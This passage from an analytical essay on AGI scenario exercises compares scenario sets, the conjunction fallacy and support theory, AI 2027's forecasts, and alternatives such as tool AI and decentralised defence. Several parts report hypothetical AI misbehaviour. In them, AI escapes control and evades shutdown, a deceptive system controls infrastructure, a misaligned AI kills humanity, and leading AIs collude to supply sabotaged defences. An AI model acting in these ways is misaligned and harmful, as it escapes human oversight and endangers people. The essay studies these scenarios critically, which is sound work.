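| Public backlash | Over 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want AI progress shut down | Makes a halt or an agreement likelier |
| Perceived AI consciousness | At least half of Americans see AI as conscious | Affects an agreement and its terms |
| Breach of the "data wall" | At least five times more useful, high-quality text | Affects whether AI automates AI research |
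| Global economic crisis | An outside shock causes a world recession | Reduces funding |
| Easier chip supply | Supply no longer limits the number of AI chips | Speeds up scaling |
| Breached safety threshold | A leading company passes a limit at which its own policy should make it pause | Affects competition and an agreement |
| 2024 US election | The result reshapes policy | Affects export controls and rivalry |
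| Sufficient information security | Leading companies can stop non-state thieves | Affects leaks and China's ability to catch up |
| Taiwan crisis | Chinese action severely disrupts chip supplies | Hinders scaling and makes a race likelier |
| Discontinuous take-off | Half-automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a month | Makes misaligned AI likelier |
| **Downstream** | | |
| Quick uptake | Over a billion people use AI weekly | Follows from capability, safety and competition |
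| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least 5 percentage points | Follows from AI's autonomy |
| Decisive strategic advantage | AI can undermine nuclear deterrence | Follows from superintelligence |

This filter keeps the nine parameters reasonably distinct, but an upstream factor usually has more than one effect. If most citizens of three major powers wanted AI shut down, their governments would face a political crisis whether or not they signed an agreement. The Centre's reason for setting aside perceived consciousness is even narrower, since people who believe a machine is conscious might treat it differently as well as regulate it differently.

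The Centre treated job loss as a consequence of AI's autonomy, while the second British edition gives job loss its own axis. Factors that the Centre set aside can still appear in its stories, as an invasion of Taiwan does in one ending, but they don't determine which stories get written.

### What the exclusions removed

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations discarded those that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and describes four exclusions:

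1. Without automated AI research, it excludes worlds that lack scalable alignment, the fourth item in the list of nine, because misaligned AI would then be less dangerous.
2. Without a safety agreement, it excludes worlds that have both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China.
3. It excludes powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.
4. It excludes a state-backed race without automated AI research.

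These exclusions alone would leave 210 combinations. The first and fourth together leave five of the eight combinations of research, alignment and rivalry. The second leaves seven of the eight combinations of the factors it covers, and the third leaves three of four. Useful agents can be present or absent in every case, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

The third exclusion is the most troubling. The Centre writes that it left out open models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. But whether to restrict open models is itself a policy question, and an official who tests a ban only against scenarios in which openness leads to disaster will probably conclude that the ban works. The British sets have the same gap. Across both editions, the three scenarios that score 5 out of 5 for open access score 1, 2 and 2 for safety.

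The coding of this exclusion is also muddled. The printed pairing removes open models where guardrails *fail*, which is the reverse of what the explanation describes. The guardrails parameter also covers only closed models and biological design tools, so it can't measure the misuse of open models. The stories partly make up for the exclusion. In "A bright winter", one ending in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, open models are plentiful and defences hold. But the companies there mostly release older or smaller models, which may fall below the Centre's threshold for "powerful".

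The second exclusion holds if the leading developer is American, because a developer that is a year ahead of everyone is at least a year ahead of China, so its lead can't be narrow. But the Centre defines a narrow lead as one in which the top American developer is "less than 1 year ahead" of the top Chinese one, and an American developer that is two years behind also meets that definition.

| Who leads all others by at least a year? | Clear front-runner? | Narrow American lead, as defined? | Without an agreement |
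|---|---|---|---|
| An American developer | Yes | No | Kept |
| A Chinese developer | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| A developer elsewhere, with the US and China level | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Nobody, with the US and China level | No | Yes | Kept |

Read literally, the exclusion removes every world in which a Chinese developer is clearly ahead and no agreement exists. The Centre probably didn't intend this. It may have assumed that a lead must be positive, in which case worlds with a Chinese front-runner remain but are coded the same way as worlds with an American one. On either reading, none of the nine parameters identifies a Chinese lead. The Government Office for Science takes the possibility more seriously and writes that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States.

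The other two exclusions are matters of judgement. Governments sometimes race for a technology before it is proven, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, so a state-backed AI race could start before AI research is automated. The first exclusion removes worlds with neither automated research nor alignment, which is close to how things stood when the Centre began work in 2024. Alignment may matter even without automated research. In the British "Open Frontier" scenario, AI systems that have not fully automated AI research still escape control, accumulate resources and evade shutdown. The exclusion loses little only if such worlds are nearly the same with or without alignment.

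### From 210 combinations to ten endings

After the exclusions, the Centre for Future Generations grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, each a typical story that stands for many combinations. It asked whether a change in one parameter would alter a story's implications or only its details. The arms-race archetype, for example, combines automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Under the four published exclusions, 24 combinations fit that description, and they differ on whether anyone has solved alignment and whether powerful open models exist, among other things. The Centre merged such variations into other stories when it thought they made no real difference, and it accepts that this lost some nuance.

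| Stage | British first edition | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Factors first identified | 27 | 25 |
| Combinations if each has two values | About 134 million | About 34 million |
| Factors kept | 5 | 9 |
| Combinations of those factors | 32 | 512 |
| Left after exclusions | 13 | 210, by the four published exclusions |
| Published | 5 scenarios | 5 scenarios with 10 endings |

In both exercises, the team made by far the largest cut when it chose its factors. The formal consistency check removed only about 60 per cent of the remaining combinations. Anyone who wants to widen a scenario set should probably look at the original list of factors before the rules for combining them.

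Later stages can also restore discarded futures. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but feedback from 20 experts outside the AI industry persuaded it to add an ending in which the rivals remain divided and avoid war. The success of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's led it to add another ending, with more developers in more countries. Both endings were added because someone noticed a missing story, not because a parameter had changed.

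The exercise set out to go beyond two axes, and the finished set has ten endings, two for each of the five scenarios, but its introduction arranges the scenarios by only speed and concentration. The Centre's projection of how much computing power developers would use for their largest training runs places the scenarios on a single scale. Its initial growth factors run from 2.5 a year in "Plateau" to 3.5 in "Take off", with the other three in between. The projection therefore separates the scenarios only by speed, although the stories differ in many other ways and the Centre warns that computing power and capability need not move together.

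Selection also affects what we can conclude from a set of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025) reports that every scenario the Centre examined involves significant transformation. But the Centre had already discarded combinations that seemed irrelevant to policymakers, and a future in which little changes could easily seem irrelevant. The agreement among the remaining scenarios is therefore weak evidence that significant transformation lies ahead. The Centre also argues that existing AI could change society a great deal if people adopted it widely, and that argument has to be judged separately.

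### How far apart the survivors are

A simple way to compare two scenarios is to add up the differences between their scores. If scenario *A* scores *aᵢ* on dimension *i* and scenario *B* scores *bᵢ*, the distance between them is

*d*(*A*, *B*) = Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

The Government Office for Science prints these scores for its second edition, so nobody has to read them off a chart:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
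|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Between Slow Burn and Take-Off the differences are 4, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 2, so the distance is 17. The largest distance the scale allows is 24. The ten distances are:

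| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

The distances between pairs of scenarios in the British set average 11.6. Five scenarios with random scores would average about 9.6, and the maximum is 14.4, so the set is well spread by this measure. Capability, one of the six dimensions, contributes about a sixth of the total distance, no more than an equal share. The first edition, whose scores the Government Office for Science also prints, averages 8.8 on five dimensions, compared with 8 for random scores and a maximum of 12.

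A correlation can show whether the other dimensions follow capability, which the average doesn't. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such pattern.

| Correlation with capability | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Access or distribution | 0.22 | −0.64 |
| Safety or security | −0.24 | −0.33 |
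| Use or adoption | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Labour displacement | No separate score | 0.76 |
| Global cooperation | −0.79 | −0.29 |

With only five scenarios, a single score can shift these figures a lot. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in its heading but 2 in an annex. Using the lower score would change −0.64 to −0.47 but leave the average distance at 11.6. Even so, the pattern is fairly clear. Security and cooperation vary more or less independently of capability in the second edition, partly because Augmented Growth scores 5 on both. Displacement and adoption tend to rise with capability, and access tends to narrow.

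Adoption is the clearest case. Both slow-progress scenarios score 3 or less on it, and the other three score 4 or 5. The Office acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely adopted, and that the opposite could happen if access were tightly restricted or if laws and institutions hindered adoption.

In such a future, a government might keep superhuman AI for its own security work while rivals do the same and the public has only limited older systems. This scenario might score 5 for capability, 4 for security and 1 for everything else. The nearest published scenario would be Slow Burn, at a distance of 8, because daily life would look much the same in both. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are also 8 apart, so a sixth scenario would fit in the set without being closer to its nearest neighbour than those two are to each other.

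The measure gives every dimension equal weight and treats every step on a scale as the same size, so it can understate or overstate how much two scenarios differ. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, yet AI is mostly safe in one, while in the other a deceptive system controls critical infrastructure. Most people would call that a very large difference. Conversely, the two first-edition scenarios that the Office merged because they overlapped were 11 apart, the second-largest distance in that set. Distances can help a team find gaps in its set, but they don't show which differences matter.

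People who use a finished set of scenarios may narrow it further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the second edition, it assumed high AI capability, kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and reinterpreted the remaining uncertainties to suit health and care. Focusing on high capability is reasonable for a department that wants to prepare for advanced AI. But all three scenarios score 4 or 5 on adoption, so the Department had no starting scenario in which capable AI exists but hospitals barely use it.

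## Why a single detailed future wins attention and belief

*AI 2027*, the AGI scenario with the largest audience, is a single story. Published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, it narrates AI's development in dated steps until machines surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. It has had millions of readers, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Its authors chose the narrative form deliberately, and some well-known experiments help explain why readers may believe a detailed future more than its authors do.

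### How AI 2027 was written

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explains why he and his co-authors wrote a story. They thought that nobody had plausibly worked through the arrival of superhuman AI to the end, and that a concrete account would give other people something to dispute. They also expected a story to reach a wide audience and feel more urgent than an abstract argument.

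Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The authors made the forecasts of computing power early and used them directly in the story. They forecast the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff later, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. They used these later forecasts to adjust the spacing of some milestones, but mainly to explain what they already thought.

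In the story, AI at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. China steals the model, and the race between the two countries intensifies. AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. The company then finds signs that its best system is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and builds AI that does what people want.

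The authors thought the race ending more likely. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a version in which humanity has much more time to solve the problem, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable. The two endings therefore share more than two years of history, and in both the United States and China eventually agree to run one type of AI on one type of chip.

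The authors also couldn't just choose the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 per cent. A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though each one will probably turn out wrong.

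Some of the most memorable details were therefore ones the authors doubted. Lifland recalls giving the goals they chose for the AI perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. The story describes human extinction in the same tone as the construction of data centres, but Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than half, and says many of his co-authors were close to half when they wrote.

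### The most likely year and the median

A footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland explains that the scenario depicts "something like our mode" and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI has arrived. If a forecaster gives some probability to a long run of late dates, the mode comes before the median, as in this invented forecast:

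| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| Later or never | 41% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 74 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

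When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when work on the scenario began, and the scenario's timeline stayed the same after his median changed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a four in five chance that events move more slowly.

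Many readers missed the distinction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded, lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere that compared the old mode with a new median. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030. That is nearly four years later than 2027, but his median had moved by only two to three years. The Project concedes that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently, and it has added an explanation to the story's foreword. Even after that, Observer (2026) described 2027 as the "prophesied AGI moment". Lifland thinks, plausibly, that the story's title is part of the reason so many people fixed on the date.

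### How added detail can raise belief

Adding an event to a story can lower the probability that the whole story comes true, but never raise it. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Steps in a story about AI are rarely independent. Suppose AI research has an 80 per cent chance of being easy to automate. If it is easy, each of the ten steps has a 98 per cent chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 58 per cent chance. Every step still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 65 per cent. It would reach its maximum of 90 per cent if the steps always succeeded or failed together.

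But people often find the longer story more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

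Another experiment in the same paper is closer to scenario writing. At a forecasting congress in 1982, 115 professional analysts in two groups each estimated the chance of one of two events in the following year. The first was a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the second was a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the two together. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so they rated the combination more than three times as likely.

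Some of the Linda result may come from wording, since a reader can take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman also found that fewer people made the error when they thought in counts. In a question about heart attacks and age, 65 per cent made it when estimating percentages, but only 25 per cent did when estimating how many of 100 men fitted each description. Wording is a weaker explanation for the analysts' answers, because nobody in that experiment saw both versions.

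Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In his second experiment, people who imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game than people who imagined a bad one. But the two groups' direct predictions of the team's record did not differ, so the effect does not always appear.

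Derek Koehler's review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argues that anyone who explains or imagines an outcome has to treat it as true for a while, and that this affects how they see the problem, interpret evidence and look for more. Readers of *AI 2027* do this for an hour or more, and its authors did it for over a year.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked people to imagine catching an invented disease. People who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, afterwards thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. The same is plausibly true of AGI futures. A robot factory is easier to picture than a slow change in how people decide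 whom to trust, so people may think the second future is less likely, whatever the evidence for it.

### Missing futures and support theory

Readers also tend not to notice what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery or the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be responsible. Some saw the whole tree, and others saw one with three branches removed.

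The missing causes should have moved into "all other problems". Most of them simply disappeared:

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column is the original 7.8 per cent plus the shares that people who saw the whole tree gave to the removed branches. Experienced mechanics were not much better at noticing the missing branches. In 1988, Edward Hirt and John Castellan pointed out that some causes could belong to more than one branch. A participant who saw no battery branch might have counted a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. That probably explains part of the effect. Scenario writers may face a similar problem, because their readers may fit a missing future into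 the nearest one on the list.

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, gives a formula for these judgements. People judge descriptions of events, and each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that *A* rather than *B* is true is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)],

where *s* is the support for each description. Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts usually increases its total support. In one of their studies, students estimated that 58 per cent of deaths had natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73 per cent.

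If four scenarios have support of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the list has no entry for anything else, the leading scenario gets 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent, when judged against the rest of the list. Adding a "something else" entry with support of 2 reduces its share to 33 per cent. Replacing that entry with three specific futures, each with support of 2, reduces it to 25 per cent and gives the three new futures almost 38 per cent together, although nobody has learned anything about the world.

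This is a problem for a list like the Forecasting Research Institute's three speeds of progress, which has no separate entry for a stall. Adding a "something else" entry would help, but probably not enough, because people underrate possibilities they have to think of themselves. The formula also implies that splitting a favourite future into five variants will make it look more likely, so a longer list is not automatically fairer.

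### What detail makes possible

A vague forecast avoids most of these traps, but nobody can learn much by checking it. *AI 2027* made enough specific claims to be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by AI Futures Project, compares the predictions for 2025 with what happened and calculates how fast events moved relative to the story. Its overall estimate is about 65 per cent of the predicted speed.

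| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. After they re-evaluated the predictions, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at about 70–90 per cent of the story's pace. The story was too fast on all of these measures, though by less than many of its critics expected.

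But grading the story with a single speed assumes that the world is following its path, only earlier or later. The last row of the table shows a different kind of error. If several companies are within two months of one another, a committee at one of them can't do much by voting to slow down, and the choice between the two endings matters much less. The grading also covers the part that was easiest to forecast. Kokotajlo and Alexander warn in the story that their forecast through 2026 is "substantially more grounded" than what follows.

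Critics also found the detail useful. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal with finding real problems in the model behind the dates, but he rejects titotal's broader view that such exercises have little value. The Project later rebuilt the model, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the improvements moved its median for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) similarly grades a detailed 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, four undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong.

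Writing a detailed scenario can also improve policy proposals. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for AGI should try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government or company would act that way given its interests. Someone whose plan is to "beat China", for example, has to explain what the winner does during its year in the lead.

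The Project describes one case in which this changed its plans. It wanted the United States and China to agree a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing the story, the team realised that a robust agreement would require technology to check compliance, much of which did not exist. So earlier in the story they added a crash programme to develop it, which became one of their policy priorities.

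The Project accepts that one good story doesn't show that a policy is good overall. It also lists drawbacks of writing scenarios, including false confidence and a tendency to anchor on the scenario one has written, and recommends writing many with different starting points. For example, it argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company must choose between losing control of its AI and losing the race, but grants that liability might work well if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. A reviewer who tested liability only against *AI 2027* would have rejected a policy that could help against misuse.

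The authors also hoped to prompt alternative scenarios. They invite them in their footnotes, and Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that the team hoped many other people would write their own. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media Reactions Criticism* reports that one reader wrote "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline". A year later, Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives had appeared. On the evidence so far, a prominent scenario attracts commentary and corrections more readily than competing scenarios, perhaps because a serious competitor takes a team a year to write.

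### AI 2040 and the missing alternatives

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that *AI 2027* gets its force from storytelling. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he objects that *AI 2027* describes no other scenarios and gives no estimates of how likely the alternatives are. He acknowledges its second ending but directs his criticism at the darker one. He calculates that if the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, the probability of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

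That number is so tiny mostly because Marcus assumes, for simplicity, that the developments are independent. If the first still has a 5 per cent chance, but each later one has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the result is about 0.04 per cent, which is small but ten million times larger. The probability of the exact story is also the wrong thing to measure, because any equally detailed account of an uneventful decade would be very unlikely too. A government needs to know how likely events are to go roughly this way, by whatever route, and neither calculation estimates that.

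Marcus's complaint about the lack of alternatives is stronger. The supplements to *AI 2027* give a range of dates, and he praises the supplement on automated coding, but they don't give a range of stories. He suggests one that *AI 2027* could have told, in which countries join a global research effort on AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Both of its endings include a deal between the United States and China, but only after the race has decided who or what is in control.

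AI Futures Project's next major scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast. Under a deal, the United States and China track down nearly all advanced chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and spend years learning to make it safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the scenario has America make only good decisions while every other country follows its own interests. He presents the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good.

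According to Rodriguez and Cox, the Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. That implies a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. Anyone who reads "AI 2040" as the Project's new forecast will therefore be badly wrong, and the title again makes that mistake easy.

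*AI 2040* also discusses other courses, including a "Plan S" that freezes AI at its current abilities. This partly answers Marcus, though the Project still developed one future in far more detail than the rest. A reader who commented on the announcement pointed out that none of the scenarios has the American government take over the AI companies, although the story describes voters who fear those companies and candidates who compete to offer drastic remedies.

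### A small circle and shared data

Groups that write about AGI often rely on the same sources. The Centre for Future Generations included Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* in its review of earlier scenario work. *AI 2027*, the OECD paper and the British scenarios all use estimates of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project on *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses AI Digest's forecasting survey. It says that the survey helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Sharing good data is sensible, but any error in the data affects every group that uses it.

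Lifland has also recorded how other people influenced him. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought the field attracted people who already expected AGI soon. In 2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. The change may have been reasonable if those people knew things he did not, but his forecast and theirs should not count as independent opinions.

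Audiences also influence what forecasters write about. AI Futures Project considers the speed of takeoff at least as important to forecast as the date of AGI, but its post about changed forecasts deals mostly with dates because newspapers had written about them. The Project also runs a tabletop game that begins at the story's April 2027, with a superhuman coder in America and a stolen copy in China. It says it starts there because that is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. Players can take events in many directions, but they all start from that race.

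Beyond these cases, the social explanation is mostly conjecture. Nobody has compared scenarios by people inside this circle with scenarios by similar experts outside it, so we don't know how much the contact narrows them. There is also no good evidence that funders or editors reward dramatic stories about AGI over duller ones, though this is plausible. Marcus claims, without offering data, that stories of imminent AGI help AI companies raise money and so speed up the race that the authors want to slow.

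### When clustering is justified

Scenarios may also resemble one another because the evidence points the same way. How much agreement should count depends on how independent the forecasts are. If *k* forecasts have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Nobody knows the correlation among AGI scenarios, but shared data and shared company both push it up.

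Scenarios have better reason to agree where past predictions have been accurate, as they have been for some AI trends. The Project found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace in 2025. It also revises its forecasts in both directions as evidence comes in. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later during 2025. In February 2026 his median for the full automation of coding was 2029, but by July he expected the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, by the end of 2028. Predictions about what AI will want, or whether two rival governments will strike a deal, have had no comparable test. Scenarios can therefore reasonably agree on computing power and coding ability over the next year or two, but they have much less reason to share a plot after that.

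Even strong evidence for one kind of future doesn't justify ignoring the others. Suppose a team has room for five scenarios and gives an 80 per cent chance to a race between America and China. If all five depict the race, none covers the remaining 20 per cent. Four scenarios with the race and one without it would better match the team's beliefs.

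## Other routes to advanced AI and other ways progress could stop

Writers on AGI often mention futures that nobody has described in detail. A detailed account names the actors and their motives, orders events so that each one is believable, and follows the consequences for people who had no part in the decisions. *AI 2027* gives such an account of a race between the United States and China. A future is underexplored if many writers mention it but few give such an account. The alternatives vary a good deal, and any judgment that one is underexplored is provisional, because a good account may exist in fiction or in Chinese-language writing.

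### Capable tools without general agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI", according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which shows the driver a route but doesn't drive the car. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more exact version in which developers would never build a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. They could build systems with one of these traits fairly freely, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and systems with two under close control. Any autonomous system would need a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Mathematical proof could supply the reason, though at present it works only for short programs and simple properties.

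People would keep making the important decisions, which should reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but they could still misuse it. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they can modify. Whoever grants access would then hold a lot of power, so he also proposes public and non-profit developers, and AI assistants with a legal duty to their users.

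The main reason for doubt is competition. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will by definition be better at acting than tools, which gives the agents' owners an economic advantage. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, also sees market pressure towards autonomy.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, attempts to measure that pressure. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", in which AI can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. Between 2025 and 2045, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. In different places, the study gives Agent World's final economy as three, 3.6 and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World's economy only about twice as large, so a minority of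 simulations with runaway growth must account for much of the difference. At the median gap of 2.6 points, it would be about two-thirds larger.

The model assumes that Agent World is safe and ties growth in Tool World to the size of the human population, so its result predictably favors Agent World. The result still conflicts with Aguirre's view that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by doing without AGI, because tools add an average of only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in the model. Sytsma calculates that safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP to justify forgoing agents. Anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously could easily value safety more highly than that, but a company deciding what to sell next year probably would not.

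Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published a detailed tool scenario in *AI Pathways* (2025). Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews and several rounds of expert feedback. It runs to 2035 and includes a timeline, enabling conditions and trade-offs, which the institute offers as a starting point for critique. People have long discussed a tool future, and one such scenario covers very little of it because it could come about in several ways. Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements* lists legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation as possible routes. A world in which insurers refuse to cover autonomous agents would be very different from one in which inspectors search for them.

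### Decentralised defence

The other scenario in *AI Pathways* develops an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for decentralised and democratic "differential defensive acceleration", which means developing technologies that help people protect themselves faster than those that help them do harm. Many groups would build these defences, such as air filters against disease or AI that runs on its user's own device and acts in that user's interests. No single government or company would need to keep control of the strongest AI.

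In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin uses the idea to object that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and filters.

In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defence and that reality would probably be messier than his story. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and a six-month lead to be decisive. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought six months mattered less, because a hostile AI would need years to build up physical infrastructure. Another reader pointed out that the defences would themselves come from AI, so if all the best systems were working together against people, they could quietly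 supply bad defences. That seems the most serious problem, because it makes decentralised defence depend on at least one capable and trustworthy AI outside the leading group.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a full alternative, with one page on preparations, one on the point where events diverge, and up to three on what follows until about 2035. He predicted that the writer would struggle to say who builds the defences before the leading AI can sabotage them. A blogger took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*. Counting the Foresight scenario, there have been at least two attempts, only one of which had expert review.

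The two Foresight futures also conflict, because decentralised defence needs capable AI to be widely available, while Aguirre's tool future restricts its release. A scenario that tried to combine them would be worth writing.

### General ability without a general system

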